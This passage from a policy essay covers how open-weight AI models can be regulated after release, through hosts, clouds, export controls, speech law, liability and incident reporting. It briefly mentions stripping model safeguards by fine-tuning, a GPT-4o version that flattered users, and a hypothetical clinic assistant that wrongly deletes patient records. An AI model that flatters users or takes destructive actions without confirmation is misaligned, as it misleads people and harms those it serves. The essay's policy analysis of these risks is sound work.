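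None of these governments held a citizens' assembly on the rules, though some of the choices would have suited one. For example, New York's definition of a catastrophe begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a developer doesn't have to plan for an incident that kills 40 people unless it also causes over $1 billion in damage. Experts can estimate how likely such an incident is, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths the threshold should require. An assembly wouldn't need to choose between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the computing threshold, which is largely a technical question.

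## What can still be enforced after the weights are public

Laws on AI models mostly apply to developers and have most of their effect before release. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights after the model passes every test, and four months later researchers find that it can reliably break into hospital computer systems. The developer can warn people and stop distributing the files, but if the model was as popular as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, people will already have downloaded it about 12 million times. Anyone who wants to limit the damage then has to work through the other organisations that handle the model.

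### From the download site to the product

| Who handles the model | What they can do | What a government could do | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | Scan uploads, show where a model came from, remove the files | Order the site to remove the model, or let it host only certified ones | Saved copies, and sites in other countries |
| Cloud company | Test the model, or refuse to offer it | Ban the company from hosting it | Private servers and foreign clouds |
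| Modifier | Repair or remove safeguards, and document the changes | Regulate people who make large changes | Anonymous modifiers, and small changes |
| Product builder | Limit the model's data and tools, require human approval, switch models | Set rules for the product, or refuse to buy it | Criminals who build their own tools |

The download site is the easiest place to start enforcement, because so many people use Hugging Face and it is an American company. But it would have a lot to check. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models there, according to War on the Rocks. Such scans can find malicious code hidden in a file, but someone has to run and test a model to learn whether it helps with cyberattacks. Known files can also be hard to remove, because websites often recognise banned files by their hash, a short code computed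 from the contents, and changing a single weight changes the hash.

Cloud companies matter most for the largest models, which few organisations can run on their own machines. They could do more than they do now. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) found only one case of a major provider publicly saying it had tested a particular Chinese model, Microsoft with DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves evaluation to the customer. A hosting ban would work well against a cloud company that offers the model as a ready-made service, but less well when a customer rents an empty server and loads the weights without telling anyone.

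People who modify released models are harder to regulate. The EU's threshold for regulating them is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's safeguards is the change that matters most for misuse, but it can take minutes and would fall below that threshold.

A product builder can protect its own customers if it knows which model it is using. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record each model's source, version, licence and file hashes, and to have a tested plan for replacing it. A company with these records could find out within minutes whether the hospital problem affected its product.

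### Export controls and the shape of a ban

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's closed models by sending it an "is informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public comment, as Lawfare explains. The restriction worked because Anthropic could switch its models off. If a developer had already published its weights, obeying the same letter would have little effect, because other people could already have copies.

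American export rules also generally exclude published software. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on model weights also excluded published weights, except for heavily retrained versions. According to the National Law Review, the rule covered a model derived from an open one only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced open one, so each larger open release would have loosened the controls on closed models.

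The Trump administration announced that it was dropping this rule, but National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the administration never formally repealed it. In July 2026 the rule was still in the federal regulations, but officials had stopped enforcing it. They could resume enforcing it without issuing a new rule or giving any notice.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious, because nobody can copy them for free. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Commerce Department can attach licence conditions to American chips in foreign data centres, though the department has done little to stop Chinese companies from renting those chips to train models. These conditions could make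 the next model harder to build and perhaps limit which models a foreign cloud offers, but they would not affect a model running on a private server.

The government might also be able to restrict access through the cloud, if that access counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether an American company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to strike down the June order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if the department can regulate remote access under current law, its power could extend far beyond one or two developers. That power might cover American clouds that run open models for foreign customers.

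Chinese models raise the opposite problem, because the US government would be trying to keep them out. The Commerce Department has a programme for foreign information technology that it could use to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. Just Security describes two ways to use it. The department could ban one company's products, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. Or it could ban a category of products, as it did in 2025 with certain connected-car technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The first approach would be simpler to apply to a developer such as Moonshot, but it would not cover other developers. Under the second, the department could use test results to define which models and uses to restrict.

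To ban Chinese models, the American government would have to decide what counts as one. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, a version improved by an American start-up, and a derivative hosted in Europe. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, raise the related issue of digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Another Lawfare article reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen in June. An American ban on all derivatives of Chinese models would include Rio's.

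By mid-October 2026, the US government had chosen none of these options. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

### Can hosts make a ban work?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants to ban any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026), he proposes that models pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before they reach the American market. The government could withdraw a model if a later test found a flaw that the first had missed, as in the hospital example.

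MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the US government could still enforce a ban on a model after its weights are published. He says most people need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law can reach all four. A ban would therefore drive the model underground, where ordinary companies and users wouldn't want to go. The standard objection is that published weights can't be withdrawn. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says that they spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy compares such a ban with those on guns and on child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

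Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* similarly proposes that cloud companies and download sites be allowed to host foreign open models only after the models pass American safety certification.

Illegal images are a closer comparison for model weights than guns are, because each gun has to be manufactured and a file can be copied for free. Governments can make such images much harder to find, though they can't get rid of them. But nearly every country agrees about those images, which is not true of AI models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order against Anthropic, and advertised it as something any company could download without worrying about borders.

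How much a partial ban achieves depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model and a ban stops 900 of them. If they all wanted to run scams, the ban might prevent about 90% of the scams. If they wanted to start a pandemic, any one of the remaining 100 might be enough. The people a ban fails to stop are also likely to be the most skilled, since they can find a copy and run it on their own machines. So MacCarthy's plan is more promising against common crimes than against the catastrophic risks he wants the tests to cover.

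MacCarthy accepts that servers and companies outside American jurisdiction are a problem. He wants the United States and China to cooperate on a few narrow dangers, and thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass American tests before entering the American market. That requirement might influence a Chinese company that wants American customers, but not someone who already has the files. The Chinese government would also have to agree to remove the files from Chinese sites.

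### Are weights speech?

Any American ban or licence would probably be challenged in court under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. When the Commerce Department considered controls on open weights in 2024, a professor at Cornell's First Amendment clinic cited *Bernstein v. United States*, as Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) reports. A federal appeals court ruled in that case in 1999 that export rules on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling carries less weight as precedent.

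In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights differ from source code because programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, while weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article adds that a law restricting weights for what they can do does not target what they express, and that courts have upheld such laws even for source code.

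Salib (2024) argues that a model's outputs, though they look more like speech, aren't anybody's speech, because the developer didn't think of them and the user only asked a question. He accepts that people use AI to produce their own speech, so a rule that restricts the tool still gets some scrutiny, though less than a direct restriction on speech. Another Lawfare article puts more weight on free-speech protections and warns lawmakers to be precise about which part of an AI system they are regulating.

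The government's reason for a restriction may therefore matter as much as whether weights are speech. A rule against models that can break into hospitals targets what a model does. But Just Security's proposal would also test Chinese models for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and a ban on that basis would look much more like censorship. It would also face a statutory obstacle, because the Commerce Department's technology programme relies on a 1977 emergency-powers law that doesn't let the president restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials" (quoted in *Marland v. Trump*). Courts used this exception to block restrictions on TikTok in 2020. According to ASIL Insights (2021), one judge found that the government partly wanted to keep out propaganda, which the exception protects. Congress meant the exception to cover information that the First Amendment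 protects, so a court might have to decide whether weights are speech before it could apply this law to them.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled and that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts have long required such protections when the government wants to approve speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor had to decide quickly and had to bear the burden of proof in a prompt court hearing. Applied to weights, a scheme would need:

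- a clear published standard, such as how much a model may improve a novice's success at a dangerous task;
- a short deadline for each decision;
- a quick appeal to a court;
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal, so that the developer doesn't have to prove the model is safe.

The last of these is difficult for AI, since current tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If the evidence is unclear, the developer can publish, and nobody can reverse that. The government's current cybersecurity test would also be a poor basis for a licence because it is classified, so developers couldn't know in advance what they had to pass. Even with a well-designed licence, the government could block the release of the weights but would still have to allow a paper explaining how to train a similar model, because the First Amendment clearly protects research papers.

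### Dividing the responsibility

The provider of a closed model usually has the power to prevent the harm it causes, but with an open model that power may be split among several people. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each should answer for the choices they controlled. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences and many states hold a bar liable for serving a drunk customer who later hurts someone.

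Suppose a start-up uses a modified open model to build an office assistant for clinics, and lets it delete files without asking for confirmation. A receptionist tells it to tidy up duplicates, and it deletes 2,000 patient records.

| Approach | Who answers for the deleted records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer answers for everything | The developer, which has never heard of the clinic | Developers may stop publishing weights |
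| Only the user's conduct counts | The receptionist or the clinic | The user couldn't see the danger |
| Hosts must check models | The host, if it offered an uncertified model | A certified model could have done the same |
| Responsibility follows control | Mainly the start-up, which let the assistant delete files | Someone has to work out who controlled what |

The last approach gives the most sensible answer here. Others might share the blame if they had hidden a problem, for example if the modifier knew that its version often deleted the wrong files and didn't say so. But the approach works less well if nobody can identify the modifier, or if the start-up has no money to compensate the clinic.

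It could also reward a developer for giving up control. A company that keeps its model closed has to monitor its customers, while one that publishes the weights can say it no longer controls anything. Buytaert avoids this by holding the developer responsible for the release itself, which is a choice it does control. For most models, he would allow publication and rely on duties further down the chain. He would let a government block a release only if there was clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with available tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he hadn't seen public evidence that any open model was that dangerous, though he expected one eventually would be.

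The second condition is easy to overlook. A government could be right that a new model is dangerous and still achieve nothing by blocking it if an equally dangerous model was already available from another country.

### What happens when people report a problem

People who use a model or are affected by it can take part after release by reporting what goes wrong. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that individuals report specific bad experiences with a particular AI system, that an administrator combine the reports over time to find patterns, and that certain patterns lead to action.

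Dai and colleagues base their proposed reporting system on the American one for vaccine side effects. A single report proves little, because people also fall ill by coincidence. But if reports of a heart problem become unusually frequent after one vaccine, officials investigate. Existing AI incident databases are less useful for spotting such patterns, because they mostly collect news stories about many different systems. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system of the kind they propose that is in mainstream use for AI.

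Informal complaints online led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, but the complaints spread partly because the flattery was widespread and often funny. If a model gave bad advice only to people with a rare disease, few people would share examples of it.

The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a public agency or a charity. The choice of administrator matters more when nobody controls every copy of a model. The developer may never hear about a problem, and can fix it only in its next version. An organisation that uses the model can fix its own copy, but it sees only the reports it receives. An outside administrator could combine reports from many products if their makers say which model each product uses.

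Imagine four tools that write up doctors' appointments. Tools A and B use the same modified version of an open model, C uses the original and D uses an unrelated model. A public agency collects reports of wrong medicine doses:

| Tool | Model | Reports per 10,000 appointments |
|---|---|---|
| A | Modified version | 12 |
| B | Modified version | 11 |
| C | Original | 2 |
| D | Unrelated model | 2 |

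The fault probably came from the modification, because C uses the same base model and has a much lower rate. No single company could have found this from its own reports. The agency can ask the modifier for a correction, ask the download site to put a warning on the file, and tell A and B to go back to the original model. If the modifier is anonymous and never replies, the other two steps still work.

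The agency can't calculate an incident rate without knowing how often people use each tool. It can reasonably ask companies that sell products for these figures, but nobody has them for people who run a model at home. A hospital with its own private copy might also never learn of a warning. Reporting works badly for deliberate misuse too. Someone who loses money to a scam email can report the scam but usually doesn't know which model wrote it, and the scammer, who does know, won't file a report.
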